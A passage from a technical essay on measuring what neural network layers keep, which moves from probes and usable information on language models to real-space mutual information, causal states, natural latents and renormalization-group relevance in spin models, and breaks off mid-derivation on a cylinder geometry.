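If Z depends only on X, the true curve lies on or below the line I(Z;Y) = I(X;Z), so a model close to the line is also close to the curve, and its compression is close to optimal. Back-off breaks that condition. If X is only the current token, the activations also depend on earlier tokens, which help to predict the next one, so I(Z;Y) can exceed I(X;Z). Some of the four-token estimates do cross the line, which Conklin and colleagues attribute to sparse data. A ratio near 1 therefore shows that the directions of the activations are about as informative about the next few tokens as about the last few, which is a weaker result than optimal compression of the text.

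The resolution is also very coarse. With 100 reference directions, the estimate can't exceed 6.6 bits. The highest one-token value for I(X;Z) among the open models was 0.15 of that maximum, or about 1 bit, even though the exact activations identify the token completely. In the second phase, different tokens produce activations in less distinct directions, which is related to the clustering that Goldfeld and colleagues described. The two-phase pattern seems robust, since it persisted with half as many reference directions and appeared on two other sets of text.

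Conklin and colleagues also correlated measures of 47 open models from six families with the models' average scores on six benchmarks. The correlation was 0.52 for optimality, −0.38 for information about the current token and an insignificant 0.08 for information about the next token. The strongest correlation, 0.76, was for preference information, which is the information that activations carry about whether human raters preferred or rejected the text the model is reading.

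The figure of 0.76 concerns a different relevance variable, the raters' verdict, and is not evidence about compression, since a model could score highly on it without compressing anything. The preferred answers in the dataset are often more correct or more relevant, so a model that represents this difference clearly should do better on tests of knowledge and reasoning, however much else it keeps. The finding does support the more general point that performance depends on which information remains as well as how much. On a benchmark of following precise instructions, for instance, preference information had a correlation of 0.39 with performance, and optimality only 0.07.

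Some reports of the two phases in language models are not independent evidence. In *How Bidirectionality Helps Language Models Learn Better via Dynamic Bottleneck Estimation*, Kowsher, Prottasha and colleagues (2025) plot fitting and compression in several small models. Their training objective first rewards information about the input, then gradually shifts to rewarding information about the output, so it partly builds in the pattern. They also list distinguishable fitting and compression phases among the conditions for a valid information plane.

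### What probes can recover

Training a probe, a small separate model that recovers a particular detail from the activations if it can, is a more concrete way to study what a layer has kept. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) used probes on three models that take both images and text. They showed each model a picture of coloured shapes and asked for a one-word reply on whether it contained a certain object, such as a blue sphere. The answer is one bit, so nearly everything else about the picture is irrelevant to it.

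The probes tested whether other details could be recovered from the residual stream and from the logits, the scores that the model gives to every possible next token. This table shows some of the results for one model, Qwen3-VL-8B, when the object was present.

| What the probe reads | Object's colour, accuracy | Object's size, accuracy | Number of other objects, average error |
|---|---|---|---|
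| Nothing (baseline) | 12% | 50% | 2.00 |
| Top 2 scores | 14% | 56% | 1.78 |
| Top 30–40 scores | 84% | 73% | 1.51 |
| 15 times as many scores | 85% | 87% | 0.84 |
| Best layer of the residual stream | 85% | 89% | 0.60 |

The top two scores, for "yes" and "no", are close to what an ideal bottleneck would keep, since they reveal hardly anything about the object except whether it is there. But 30 to 40 scores are enough to recover its colour about as well as from the residual stream. Some questions mention the colour, which helps the probe, but probes also recovered properties that the question did not mention. Details of the other objects are harder to recover from the scores, so the scores do retain more information about what the question was about.

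It is less clear that the model should have discarded these details. Users may ask a general-purpose model a follow-up question about anything in the picture, and, as Fedzechkina and colleagues point out, it isn't clear what Y is for such a model. The possibility of follow-up questions could explain why the residual stream keeps so much, since the model can read it again while producing later tokens. It can't explain why the logits keep these details, because the model can't read the logits again. Small variations in the scores of very unlikely tokens have almost no effect on the prediction error, so training probably does little to remove them.

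Convolutional networks lose more as the input passes through their layers. Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026), in *Layer-Wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, examined nine networks trained on ImageNet. For each layer, they trained a linear decoder to reconstruct small patches of the layer's input from its output at the same location. R² is the fraction of the variance in the patches that the decoder recovers. In seven of the nine networks, R² fell from close to 1 at the first layer whose filters cover more than one position to only 0.1 to 0.4 at the last such layer.

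To find out how much of this loss was due to training, they replaced each layer's weights with random ones of the same shape. The results barely changed. Across 13 trained models, including versions trained on smaller datasets, the average difference (trained minus random) ranged from −0.10 to +0.04. It was negative in ten of them, so trained weights usually passed on slightly less than random ones. The best predictor of recoverability was the number of independent directions in which the input patches varied, relative to the number of output channels. Most of the loss in these layers therefore comes from squeezing many numbers into fewer, which a random layer also does. This measure covers one layer and one location at a time. Neighbouring patches overlap, so some of what is missing at one location may be present at the next.

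### Counting only what a decoder can extract

Most of these findings are compatible because they concern different quantities. A language model can keep every prompt distinct while its activations for different tokens come to point in more similar directions. A linear probe may still recover an object's colour from those activations, because it can amplify small differences that a coarse estimate misses. Trained transformers discard essentially no information about their prompts, as measured by exact mutual information. At a coarser resolution, some networks lose detail during training, by an amount that depends on the architecture, the task and the resolution.

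Someone who wants to simplify a network needs a measure that falls when a detail becomes practically inaccessible. Yilun Xu and colleagues proposed a candidate in 2020, usable information, also called V-information, where V is a set of permitted decoders. The usable information that Z carries about X is

I_V(Z→X) = H_V(X) − H_V(X|Z).

H_V(X|Z) is the lowest average log loss, −log₂ q(x|z), that a decoder q in V can achieve when predicting X from Z. H_V(X) is the lowest average log loss without access to Z. If V contains every possible decoder, the difference between the two, the usable information, is ordinary mutual information. If V contains only linear decoders, a detail counts only if a linear decoder can extract it. The definition also applies with the label or any other variable in place of X. The R² of Spiridonov and colleagues is closely related, because when decoders make Gaussian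 predictions of fixed width, usable information is proportional to the reduction in squared error.

In the two-bit example, suppose a layer holds the first bit of X and a second value that records whether the two bits agree. Together these values determine the second bit, so the layer's mutual information with the second bit is 1 bit. A decoder that can only add up weighted inputs does no better than guessing, so the usable information is zero. If the next layer computes the second bit and stores it directly, the usable information rises to 1 bit, while the mutual information stays the same.

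The data processing inequality does not hold for usable information, which can rise from one layer to the next. The inequality therefore no longer supports the picture of a network as a chain of ever tighter encoders. The measure also changes if someone recodes the activations in a reversible way. It is undefined until the user chooses V, so two researchers with different decoders can reach different conclusions about the same layer.

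Spiridonov and colleagues tried wider, nonlinear decoders and found that, in layers with a real bottleneck, recovery kept improving with width, so their figures are only lower bounds on what those layers preserve. The choice of decoder had less effect on whether trained or random weights preserved more, and the widest decoder and the linear one gave the same result in 18 of 20 cases. Unlike the Gaussian bottleneck, their measure gives more weight to directions in which the input varies a lot. Because it is an average, a detail that matters only for rare inputs hardly affects it.

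To find out what the output needs, it is natural to base V on the network's remaining layers, because they turn Z into the output. For an early layer, though, that means training decoders almost as large as the network. A successful decoder also shows only that the information is available, as Fedzechkina and colleagues stress about probes in general. To establish that the network uses a detail, an experimenter has to change it in the activations and see whether the output changes.

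## Relevance as information about distant variables

Fedzechkina and colleagues pointed out that it isn't clear what Y should be for a general-purpose language model. Physicists face the same difficulty with a magnet, which has no label to predict. They mostly care about its large-scale behaviour, which suggests that Y for any small region should be the parts of the system far from it.

### A block, a buffer and an environment

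Koch-Janusz and Ringel turned this idea into an algorithm in *Mutual Information, Neural Networks and the Renormalization Group* (2017; in print 2018). The algorithm needs only samples of the whole system, such as snapshots of a simulated magnet.

1. Choose a small block of neighbouring variables, V.
2. Surround it with a buffer, B, about as wide as the block, and ignore the variables in it.
3. Call the variables beyond the buffer the environment, E.
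4. Compute a small set of new variables, H, from V by an adjustable rule p(h|v), which may include randomness.
5. Adjust the rule until I(H;E), the real-space mutual information, is as large as possible.
6. Apply the rule to every block to get a smaller system, and repeat the procedure on that system for a still coarser description.

This is a form of the information bottleneck, with V as the input, E as the relevance variable and H as the description. The user limits how many values H can take instead of choosing β. I(H;E) can't exceed either the entropy of H or I(V;E), the information that the whole block carries about the environment.

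One example is a long row of spins, each up or down equally often, in which neighboring spins match 90% of the time. The environment is everything to the right of the buffer.

| Spins in the buffer | Bits the block gives about the environment |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.531 |
| 1 | 0.320 |
| 3 | 0.125 |
| 9 | 0.008 |

The last spin of the block carries all of this information, because the other spins add nothing once it is known. The best one-bit H therefore copies the last spin, and a majority vote over the block does worse.

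The buffer keeps short-range patterns from counting as relevant. Suppose each site also holds a random bit that matches the bit of one neighbour and is independent of everything else. Without a buffer, a pair that straddles the edge of the block gives the block and the environment a full bit of shared information, more than the spins do. A buffer of one site reduces the pair's contribution to zero.

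The relevance variable E consists of the system's own variables, so nobody has to provide labels. The user still chooses the size of the block, the width of the buffer, and the number and type of variables in H. The user must also know which variables are near each other, which is obvious in a magnet.

### Spins, dimers and noise

Koch-Janusz and Ringel first tested the method on the two-dimensional Ising model, a square grid of spins in which neighbours tend to align. For a block of two by two spins and a single binary H, the learned rule weighted all four spins equally, which is essentially the majority rule physicists had long used. For larger blocks, the rule gave most weight to the spins on the edge. They also coarse-grained grids of 128 by 128 spins up to four times. Grids that started below the critical temperature became more ordered at each step, and those that started above it became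 less ordered, which located the critical temperature to within 1%.

The dimer model is a harder test. Dimers are rods that lie on the edges of a square grid so that every corner touches exactly one rod. At large scales, the variables that describe this system are averages of a local "electric field" rather than individual rods. Physicists had found this description through a mathematical mapping. The algorithm was not given the mapping, but it found patterns that measure these fields.

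Koch-Janusz and Ringel then added extra spins as noise, tightly bound in pairs, with each pair independent of the dimers and the other pairs. The algorithm gave them almost no weight. For comparison, they trained a restricted Boltzmann machine, a small network that models a probability distribution, to reproduce the same data. With few hidden units, it learned the noisy pairs but not the dimers. With more units, it also learned dimer patterns, but not the ones that measure the electric field. A description that reproduces the data well can therefore omit everything relevant to distant variables. The same could happen with sparse autoencoders, since their training rewards accurate reconstruction of activations.

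Lenggenhager, Gökmen and colleagues (2018), in *Optimal Renormalization Group Transformation from Information Theory*, explain why the resulting descriptions are simple. They prove that if the original interactions are short-range and H keeps all the block's information about the environment, so that I(H;E) = I(V;E), then coarse-graining does not increase the range of the interactions. H usually has too few values to keep all of this information, but for the one-dimensional Ising model they calculated that long-range and many-spin interactions shrink as H keeps more of it.

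The original algorithm was too slow for most systems. *Statistical physics through the lens of real-space mutual information* (Gökmen, Ringel and colleagues, 2021) replaced the algorithm's estimate of I(H;E) with one from a neural network that scores how well a value of H and an environment fit together. The network is trained to score true pairs above mismatched ones, and its scores give a lower bound on the mutual information. With K samples in a batch, the bound can't exceed log₂ K bits. The scoring network and the coarse-graining rule are trained together, and the new version is several orders of magnitude faster.

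They applied it to dimers that attract each other when they lie side by side, with two binary variables in H. At low temperatures, H carried exactly 2 bits about the environment, enough to identify which of four ordered arrangements the whole system was in. Above the transition temperature, the information fell as a power of the buffer's width. They estimated a scaling dimension of 1.00037 from the correlations of one learned pattern; theory predicts 1. For systems at a critical point, a separate proof links the best H to the most relevant operators of the theory.

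Trained networks are not physical systems in thermal equilibrium, but the method may not require equilibrium. A companion paper, *Symmetries and phase diagrams with real-space mutual information neural estimation* (2021), applied it to a model of particles that clump together and break apart, which never reaches equilibrium. The method located the model's phase transition, although no proof yet explains why it works in such cases.

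### Information about the whole future

In a sequence, distant can mean later. Bialek, Nemenman and Tishby, in *Predictability, complexity and learning*, define predictive information as the mutual information between a stretch of the past and the future. If the statistics don't change over time, and S(T) is the entropy of a stretch of length T, then

I(past;future) = S(T) + S(T′) − S(T + T′),

where T′ is the length of the future. Any part of the entropy that grows in proportion to length cancels out. As T′ grows without limit, what remains is the part of S(T) that grows more slowly than T.

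A stretch of N spins in the row above has an entropy of 0.469N + 0.531 bits, and its predictive information is 0.531 bits for any N. Only about 1% of the 47.4 bits in 100 spins helps to predict the rest of the row. *Complexity Through Nonextensivity* points out that this share tends to zero as the observation grows longer.

Bialek and colleagues distinguish three ways predictive information can behave as the past gets longer. It stays finite in the row of spins. It grows logarithmically if the observer also learns the values of a fixed number of unknown parameters from the past. It can grow as a power of the past's length if there is always more structure to learn, and they saw hints that language belongs to this class.

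Predictive information measures how much information the past contains about the future. *Computational Mechanics* (Shalizi and Crutchfield, 2001) describes what that information is by grouping pasts into causal states. Two pasts belong to the same causal state if and only if every possible future, of every length, has the same probability after both. This is the coarsest grouping of pasts that keeps all the predictive information. The bottleneck would return the same grouping if Y were the whole future and β were large enough to prevent any loss of information about Y.

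The entropy of the causal state, known as the statistical complexity, is the memory that perfect prediction requires. In the row of spins, the causal state is the last spin seen. It takes 1 bit to store but gives only 0.531 bits of information about the future. *What Is a Pattern in Statistical Mechanics?* (2026) applies causal states to one-dimensional spin models. It also describes transient states, which an observer passes through before settling into the recurring ones.

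Predicting the whole future can require distinguishing situations that give the same prediction for the next symbol. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, give the example of a sequence that repeats a 0, a 1 and a random choice of 0 or 1. An observer who knows this pattern but has seen no digits gives a 50% chance to a 0 coming next. An observer who has just seen a 0 and then a 1 gives the same chance, because the random digit comes next, but also knows that the digit after it will be a 0. The two situations are therefore equivalent if Y is the next digit, but not if Y is the whole future.

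### Coarse descriptions that predict themselves

Anyone who simplifies a system that changes over time may want the simple description to be enough to predict its own future. Rosas, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *Software in the natural world*, make this precise. Let X be the detailed system and Z = f(X) a coarse description of it. Z is informationally closed if, for every length L,

I(past of Z; next L values of Z) = I(past of X; next L values of Z).

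If a description Z is closed, the details it leaves out add nothing to predictions of Z. For example, suppose that at each step bit a flips if bit b is 1, and b then takes a new random value. A description that keeps only a isn't closed, because the past of a gives no information about its next value, while a and b together determine it. A description that keeps both bits is closed.

Rosas and colleagues prove that this condition is equivalent to a form of causal closure, in which Z's past contains every distinction in X's past that matters for Z's future. If X omits something that influences the system, the result applies only to prediction, not to the effects of interventions.

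Closure alone doesn't make a description useful. Bit b on its own is closed because nothing predicts it, and a description that never changes is also closed. Rosas and colleagues deal with such cases by comparing causal states, since pure noise has only one causal state. *Emergence* (2025), a review, also says it is unclear how closure relates to novelty, another common criterion for emergence. For a network, closure could test whether a set of features is complete enough to follow through a computation, but the user would still need to choose an observable that makes the features worth following.

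### Information found in many places

To explain why different minds might arrive at the same concepts, John Wentworth proposes that good abstractions summarize the information that is relevant far away. The essay *What is it that makes the concept of "pencil" a good abstraction?* gives the example of a gear. Any patch of the metal reveals how fast the gear is turning, and that speed helps predict the motion of every other patch. The essay argues that this kind of redundancy is equivalent to carrying information at a distance.

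Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, turn this into two conditions on a hidden variable Λ and observable variables X₁ to Xₙ.

- Mediation. The observables are independent of each other once Λ is known. In the approximate version, D(p(Λ,X)‖p(Λ)Πp(Xᵢ|Λ)) ≤ ε.
- Redundancy. Each observable determines Λ on its own. In the approximate version, H(Λ|Xᵢ) ≤ ε for every i.

A variable that meets both conditions is a natural latent. The temperature of a gas in equilibrium is an example, if the observables are the detailed states of chunks far apart in the gas. We can determine the temperature from any one chunk, and once we know it, the chunks' states give no further information about each other.

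The main theorem concerns two models that make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂, each with its own hidden variable that satisfies mediation. The first model's variable is guaranteed to be a function of the second's, whatever the second's is, if and only if the first model's variable is a natural latent. The "only if" half holds because X₁ always satisfies mediation, so the second model could use X₁ itself as its hidden variable. The first model's variable must therefore be a function of X₁ and, by the same argument, of X₂.

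This guarantee would be useful for interpretability, because it would establish when a human concept must have a counterpart in a network that makes the same predictions. But natural latents often don't exist. For two observables, an exact one exists only if some function of X₁ always equals some function of X₂, and the observables are independent given that shared value. In the earlier two-bit example, where Y copies the first bit of X with 10% errors, a function of X can always equal a function of Y only if both are constant, and a constant doesn't mediate between X and Y. The first bit satisfies mediation exactly but misses redundancy by 0.469 bits, almost half its entropy. Real-space mutual information, by contrast, returns the best available H even when none is perfect.

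### Distance along a text

Distance in text can be measured by the number of words or tokens between two passages. In 2017 Henry Lin and Max Tegmark reported that the mutual information between two symbols in natural text falls roughly as a power of the distance between them. In the row of spins it falls exponentially, so almost none remains across a buffer of a few dozen spins. A power law has no characteristic length, so no buffer width clearly separates short-range from long-range information in text.

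Scoring symbols one at a time can miss a lot, as in the two-bit example. If a sequence consists of triples, each with two random bits followed by a third that is 1 only when they differ, no two symbols carry any information about each other. Zhuo Chen and colleagues, in their 2025 work on a scaling law they call L²M, therefore estimated the information between whole adjacent passages, using probabilities from large language models. This information grew as a power of the passages' length, which supports the old hint about language, at least for text as those models represent it.

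They conclude that a model's stored state must grow at least as fast as this information for the model to keep using longer contexts well. Transformers can meet this condition because they store activations for every token they have read. A model that compresses the past into a fixed-size state can't meet it once the context is long enough.

Real-space mutual information works for magnets at their critical temperature, where correlations also follow power laws, so power laws alone don't rule it out for text. The more serious difference between magnets and text is that a magnet's forces are local. If they act only between neighbours, a block V can interact with its environment E only through the buffer B, so I(V;E|B) = 0. Text has no such rule, and the last chapter of a novel can repeat a name from the first chapter that appears nowhere in between.

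Transformers are not local either, because attention lets each position read from any earlier position within a single layer. The activations at token 1,000 can therefore depend on token 1 even if the activations at the tokens in between contain no information about it. A buffer of tokens still excludes correlations between close neighbours, and I(H;E) is still well defined. But the tokens on either side of the buffer may remain dependent even when the buffer is known, and the proof that a good H keeps interactions short-range no longer applies.

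### Distance through the layers

Depth is the other natural measure of distance. V could be the activations in layer 5 and E those in layer 20, with the layers in between as the buffer. If V, B and E each include the residual streams of all tokens, the buffer screens V off from E, but it doesn't filter anything out. Nikolaou and colleagues showed that every layer almost surely preserves all the information in the prompt.

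The same problem affects Wentworth's version of the idea. By the data processing inequality, information about the first stage of a long chain can't increase from one stage to the next. It also can't fall below zero, so the loss per stage must shrink towards zero, and the later stages must preserve almost perfectly any information that survives far along the chain. In a gas, only a few quantities such as its energy survive, whereas in a transformer the entire prompt does.

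Residual connections cause a problem for smaller blocks. A feature that layer 5 writes into the residual stream can stay there until layer 20 reads it, even if no layer in between uses it. A buffer made of the outputs of layers 6 to 19 would miss this feature, while one made of the stream itself would contain it. Adding noise or allowing only simple decoders could make information fade with depth, but the result would then depend on the noise or the decoders as well as on the network.

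### Beliefs about the future in small transformers

The future of the text is a better relevance variable for a language model, because it needs only the order of the tokens and no buffer. Shai and colleagues tested whether transformers represent the information it requires. They generated training data from hidden Markov models, which move at random between a few hidden states and emit a token at each step. An ideal observer who knows the rules but can't see the state holds a belief, which is a list of probabilities for the hidden states. If η is the current belief and the matrix T⁽ˣ⁾ gives the probability of emitting token x and moving between each pair of states, the belief after seeing x is

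η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾/(ηT⁽ˣ⁾1),

where 1 is a column of ones that normalizes the result. The belief determines the probabilities of all possible futures, and beliefs that keep recurring correspond to causal states.

The first process, Mess3, has three hidden states and three tokens. The possible beliefs about its hidden state form a fractal inside a triangle. Shai and colleagues trained a transformer to predict the next token, then fitted a linear map from the 64 numbers in its final residual stream to the correct beliefs. The mapped activations reproduced the fractal. The pattern emerged gradually during training, and it also appeared on held-out data when they fitted the map to only 20% of the examples. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs before fitting, the map sent every point to the centre of the triangle.

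Mess3 can't show whether the network represents information about tokens beyond the next one, because beliefs that are far apart also give different next-token predictions. The second process, which produces the triples of bits described above, has 36 distinct beliefs, many of which give the same next-token prediction. Distances between the network's representations of these beliefs closely matched distances between the beliefs themselves (R² = 0.95), but matched distances between next-token predictions much less well (R² = 0.31). The network therefore keeps information about the future that it doesn't need for its immediate prediction, probably because the same distinctions affect its later predictions.

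For the triples, no single layer represented the beliefs well. The map worked only when Shai and colleagues joined the residual streams of all layers, which also gave the map more parameters to fit. The last layer can lose distinctions that don't affect the next token, so someone who studies one layer at a time could miss information about the whole future.

These processes are far simpler than language. A process with n hidden states has at most log₂ n bits of predictive information, so the five-state process behind the triples has at most 2.3 bits, while the L²M estimates for text keep growing with length. Shai and colleagues expect that for natural language the list of beliefs would have more entries than the residual stream has dimensions, so a model would have to compress it. They also didn't test whether the network uses the represented beliefs to make its predictions.

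## Relevant operators at a fixed point, and when long-range information selects them

In the renormalization group, a term in a theory is relevant if it grows stronger when a physicist repeatedly coarse-grains the theory and changes the unit of length to match. For example, when Koch-Janusz and Ringel coarse-grained their simulated magnets, small departures from the critical temperature grew at each step.

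This definition does not use information, but it does require each step to produce a theory of the same kind as the one before, so that the strength of a term can be compared before and after the step.

### One renormalization step

In a theory of a magnet, each arrangement x of the spins has a probability proportional to e^(−E(x)), where E is the energy in units of the temperature. E is a sum of interaction terms, or operators, each multiplied by a coupling. For example, one operator is the sum of the products of neighbouring spins. Another is the sum of the spins themselves, and its coupling is the external magnetic field.

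1. Coarse-grain. Choose a rule p(x′|x) that replaces each block of spins with a new variable, and sum over the old spins. The energy E′ of the new variables, as Lenggenhager and colleagues write it, follows from e^(−E′(x′)) = Σ p(x′|x) e^(−E(x)), where the sum runs over x.
2. Rescale. If the blocks are b sites wide, make b sites the new unit of length. Neighbouring blocks are then one unit apart, as neighbouring spins were before.

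The couplings in E′ usually differ from those in E, and repeated steps move them along a path, the flow.

In the long row of spins where neighbours match 90% of the time, the correlation between neighbours is 0.8. If the rule keeps every second spin (b = 2), the new neighbours were two sites apart in the old row, so their correlation is 0.8² = 0.64. Further steps give 0.41, 0.17 and 0.03. The coupling J between neighbours, whose hyperbolic tangent equals the correlation, falls from 1.10 to 0.76, 0.44, 0.17 and 0.03.

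A fixed point is a theory that a step leaves unchanged. In the row of spins, each step turns a correlation c into c², so the fixed points are c = 1, where all the spins agree, and c = 0, where they are independent. One step takes c from 0.99 to about 0.98, which nearly doubles its distance from 1. A step from c = 0.01 gives 0.0001, which is much closer to 0. A small change in the strength of this interaction is therefore relevant at the first fixed point and irrelevant at the second. Whether an operator is relevant depends on the fixed point.

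### Growth rates in the two-dimensional Ising model

Most theories have many couplings, and each step mixes them. Close to a fixed point, though, a step acts on small deviations approximately like a matrix. The eigenvectors of this matrix are combinations of couplings that a step only multiplies by a number, the eigenvalue λ. A combination is relevant if λ is greater than 1, irrelevant if it is smaller, and marginal if λ = 1. Two steps with blocks of side b have the same effect as one step with blocks of side b², so λ has to be a power of b:

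λ = b^y, with y = d − Δ.

Here d is the number of spatial dimensions and Δ is the operator's scaling dimension. At the fixed point, the operator's correlations fall with distance r as r^(−2Δ). The formula for y combines two effects. All b^d sites in a block contribute to the operator's sum, but the operator's typical fluctuation at the scale of a block is smaller by a factor of b^Δ.

The two-dimensional Ising model has known exponents at its critical fixed point. With blocks of side 2, they give these factors:

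| Change to the model | Δ | y | Factor per step | Factor after five steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| External field | 1/8 | 15/8 | 3.67 | 664 |
| Temperature | 1 | 1 | 2 | 32 |
| Stretching the grid in one direction | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Leading irrelevant operators | 4 | −2 | 0.25 | 0.001 |

After five steps, each block covers 32 by 32 original spins. If the magnet started 0.1% above its critical temperature, the blocks behave like spins about 3% above it. After ten steps the deviation is about 100%, so the magnet looks disordered at scales of roughly 1,000 sites, though it looks critical at shorter scales.

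Ebel, Kennedy and Rychkov computed these factors numerically in *Rotations, Negative Eigenvalues, and Newton Method in Tensor Network Renormalization Group* (2024). They wrote the model as a grid of identical tensors, which are arrays of numbers with four indices, one for each neighbour. Each step merged tensors into a grid half as wide while approximately preserving the partition function, the sum of e^(−E) over all arrangements. They found eigenvalues of 1.9996 for the temperature and 3.6684 for the field, compared with exact values of 2 and 3.6680. The two computed marginal eigenvalues, which correspond to stretching the grid along an axis or a diagonal, were 1.0015 and 0.9980.

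Their calculation also shows how strongly a relevant coupling can amplify a small error. They located the critical temperature to about one part in ten billion and then applied the step repeatedly. The tensors approached the critical fixed point for about 23 steps, then moved away towards the fixed point for an ordered magnet, because the error in temperature had doubled at every step.

One of the irrelevant operators with exponent −2 depends on direction relative to the grid. Its effect shrinks to a thousandth after five steps, so a magnet on a square grid looks the same in every direction at large scales. But if the horizontal interactions are stronger than the vertical ones, correlations extend further horizontally at every scale, and coarse-graining does not remove the difference.

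A fixed point determines how fast each operator grows or shrinks, but not how much of it a particular magnet starts with. In *Irrelevant operators in the two-dimensional Ising model*, Caselle, Hasenbusch and colleagues compared possible irrelevant operators with exact and numerical results. They found no sign of the leading operator that is the same in all directions, although its exponent is also −2. They conjecture that the only irrelevant operators in the model with nearest-neighbour interactions alone are those that arise because the grid's directions are not all equivalent. On a triangular grid, the first of these has exponent −4, so five steps reduce its effect to about a millionth.

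The square and triangular grids have different critical temperatures, 2.27 and 3.64 in units of the interaction strength. But at those temperatures they both flow to the same fixed point, so the magnetization vanishes with the same exponent, 1/8, as each grid warms to its critical temperature. This agreement, which physicists call universality, also holds between materials that have little in common at small scales, such as a liquid at its critical point and a magnet with one preferred axis. Only two couplings are relevant at the Ising fixed point, so the microscopic differences fade and an experimenter has to tune only two quantities to reach it.

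### What depends on the scheme

Nothing in these examples would grow without rescaling. In the row of spins, two spins that started two sites apart have a correlation of 0.64 both before and after the step. The correlation between neighbours changed only because the unit of length changed.

When the variables are real numbers, a step usually rescales their size too. Suppose a coarse-graining averages independent random numbers in pairs. The mean, the variance, and the third and fourth cumulants describe the shape of the distribution. The third cumulant measures asymmetry, and the fourth measures how heavy the tails are compared with a Gaussian's. We can track how each of them changes when we take plain averages, and when we also multiply every average by √2:

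| Quantity | Factor per step, plain average | Factor per step, average times √2 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1 | 1.41 |
| Variance | 0.5 | 1 |
| Third cumulant | 0.25 | 0.71 |
| Fourth cumulant | 0.125 | 0.5 |

With plain averages, nothing grows and the distribution collapses to a single value. Multiplying the averages by √2 keeps the variance constant, and the fixed points are then Gaussian distributions with mean zero. A nonzero mean is relevant, the variance is marginal, and asymmetry and heavy tails are irrelevant. This is the central limit theorem in renormalization terms. Both columns use the same data and blocks, so whether the mean counts as relevant depends only on the rescaling.

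Rescaling also needs a system large enough to repeat the step. With b = 2, a grid 32 sites wide shrinks to a single block after five steps. Kline and Palmer point out that the fixed-point description relies on infinitely many variables, because otherwise the coarse model doesn't belong to the same space of models as the original.

Some eigenvalues describe the coarse-graining rule rather than the magnet. When Ebel and colleagues added a quarter turn of the grid to each step, the eigenvalues for temperature and field barely changed, but the marginal ones switched from about 1 to about −1. The largest irrelevant eigenvalue they found rose from 0.63 to 0.78. This eigenvalue belongs to an operator whose contributions cancel when summed over the grid, so it has no effect on the magnet's bulk properties. But it determines how fast the tensors approach the fixed point, and someone who only watched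 them converge would measure 0.63 instead of the physical value of 0.25. The calculation was not precise enough to pick out 0.25 among the eigenvalues that depend on the rule. For any new system, it would be wise to compute eigenvalues with several rules and trust only the eigenvalues that agree across them.

A bad rule can also make the analysis impossible. Keeping a fraction of the spins works in one dimension, but Lenggenhager and colleagues cite it as a failure in two, because the new energy doesn't stay simple. They think that no single rule suits every system, and that the flow remains tractable only if new couplings don't multiply at each step.

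### Irrelevant couplings that still matter

If a coupling shrinks at every step, it is tempting to set it to zero. The standard counterexample comes from magnets in more than four dimensions. In Landau's theory, the free energy for an average magnetization m is

f(m) = ½tm² + ¼um⁴,

where t measures how far the temperature is above its critical value and u is the quartic coupling. The magnet settles at the value of m that minimizes f. Below the critical temperature t is negative, and the minimum is at m = √(−t/u), or at the same value with the opposite sign.

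Above four dimensions, the Gaussian fixed point, where u = 0, governs the critical behaviour. There t has exponent 2 and u has exponent 4 − d, so in five dimensions, five steps with b = 2 multiply t by 1,024 and divide u by 32. But if u is zero and t is negative, f decreases without limit as m grows, so the magnetization is unbounded. The quartic coupling is dangerously irrelevant, meaning that it shrinks under renormalization but setting it to zero still changes large-scale behaviour. *Regularity Properties and Pathologies of Position-Space Renormalization-Group Transformations* applies the term to irrelevant variables that make the free energy per site, or one of its low-order derivatives, diverge.

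Dropping u also gives a wrong exponent. *Hyperscaling above the upper critical dimension* (2014) notes that in five dimensions, a naive calculation at the Gaussian fixed point predicts that the magnetization falls as |t|^(3/4) near the critical temperature, whereas Landau's theory gives the correct law, |t|^(1/2). If the temperature moves 100 times closer to its critical value, the magnetization should fall by a factor of 10, but the naive calculation gives 32.

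Berche, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Phase transitions above the upper critical dimension*, credit the correction to Michael Fisher, who explained it in a course in 1982. Fisher kept u in the scaling formula. When renormalization has brought t to a fixed size, u has shrunk in proportion to |t|^(1/2) in five dimensions. Since the magnetization m is proportional to u^(−1/2), this contributes a factor of |t|^(−1/4), which changes the exponent from 3/4 to 1/2. The error came from assuming that m has a finite limit as u goes to zero, not from the renormalization group itself.

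Whether u is dangerous depends on the observable. Kenna and Berche (2024), in *Scaling and Finite-Size Scaling above the Upper Critical Dimension*, explain that the magnetization varies as u^(−1/2) and the specific heat as 1/u, but that the susceptibility, the response to a small field, does not depend on u. In Landau's theory the susceptibility equals 1/(2|t|) below the critical temperature, so letting u go to zero causes no problem in calculating it.

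It took decades to establish which observables u affects. Fisher's correction covered the free energy and the quantities derived from it, and Berche and colleagues argue that correlations need a similar correction. With that correction, the correlation length of a finite five-dimensional magnet with periodic boundaries grows as L^(5/4) near the critical temperature, faster than the magnet's width L. A coupling's growth rate is therefore not enough to decide whether to drop it, and the same could be true of a feature in a neural network.

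### The cylinder

Renormalization ranks operators by scaling dimension, while real-space mutual information ranks descriptions of a block by how much they reveal about its distant environment. Gordon, Banerjee, Koch-Janusz and Ringel (2020) proved in *Relevance in the Renormalization Group and in Information Theory* that, under certain conditions, the same operator ranks first in both.

Spins lie on a grid rolled into a very long cylinder, with L spins around its circumference. The block V is a short section of the cylinder, the buffer is the next section along, and the environment E lies beyond the buffer. The buffer length L_B is the number of steps from the last ring of V to the first ring of E. The best encoder p(h|v) minimizes I(V;H) − βI(H;E).

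The proof uses the transfer matrix, which has a row and a column for every possible state of one ring of spins. Each entry is the weight that the interactions give to a pair of states on neighbouring rings. Multiplying the matrix by itself adds up over all the states of the ring in between, so its L_B-th power connects the edge of V to the edge of E. If its eigenvalues are λ₀ > λ₁ > λ₂ and so on, the share of eigenvector i in this connection is proportional to (λᵢ/λ₀)^L_B. The leading eigenvector, with λ₀, contributes no dependence between V and E. The others do, and the one with λ₁ fades most slowly. After a wide buffer, it is the only one that matters:

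p(v|e) = p(v)(1 + ε r_v r_e), with ε = (λ₁/λ₀)^L_B.

Here r_v depends only on the last ring of V. It is that ring's entry in the second eigenvector divided by its entry in the leading one, and r_e is the same ratio for the first ring of E. Both have mean 0 and variance 1, so ε is their correlation.

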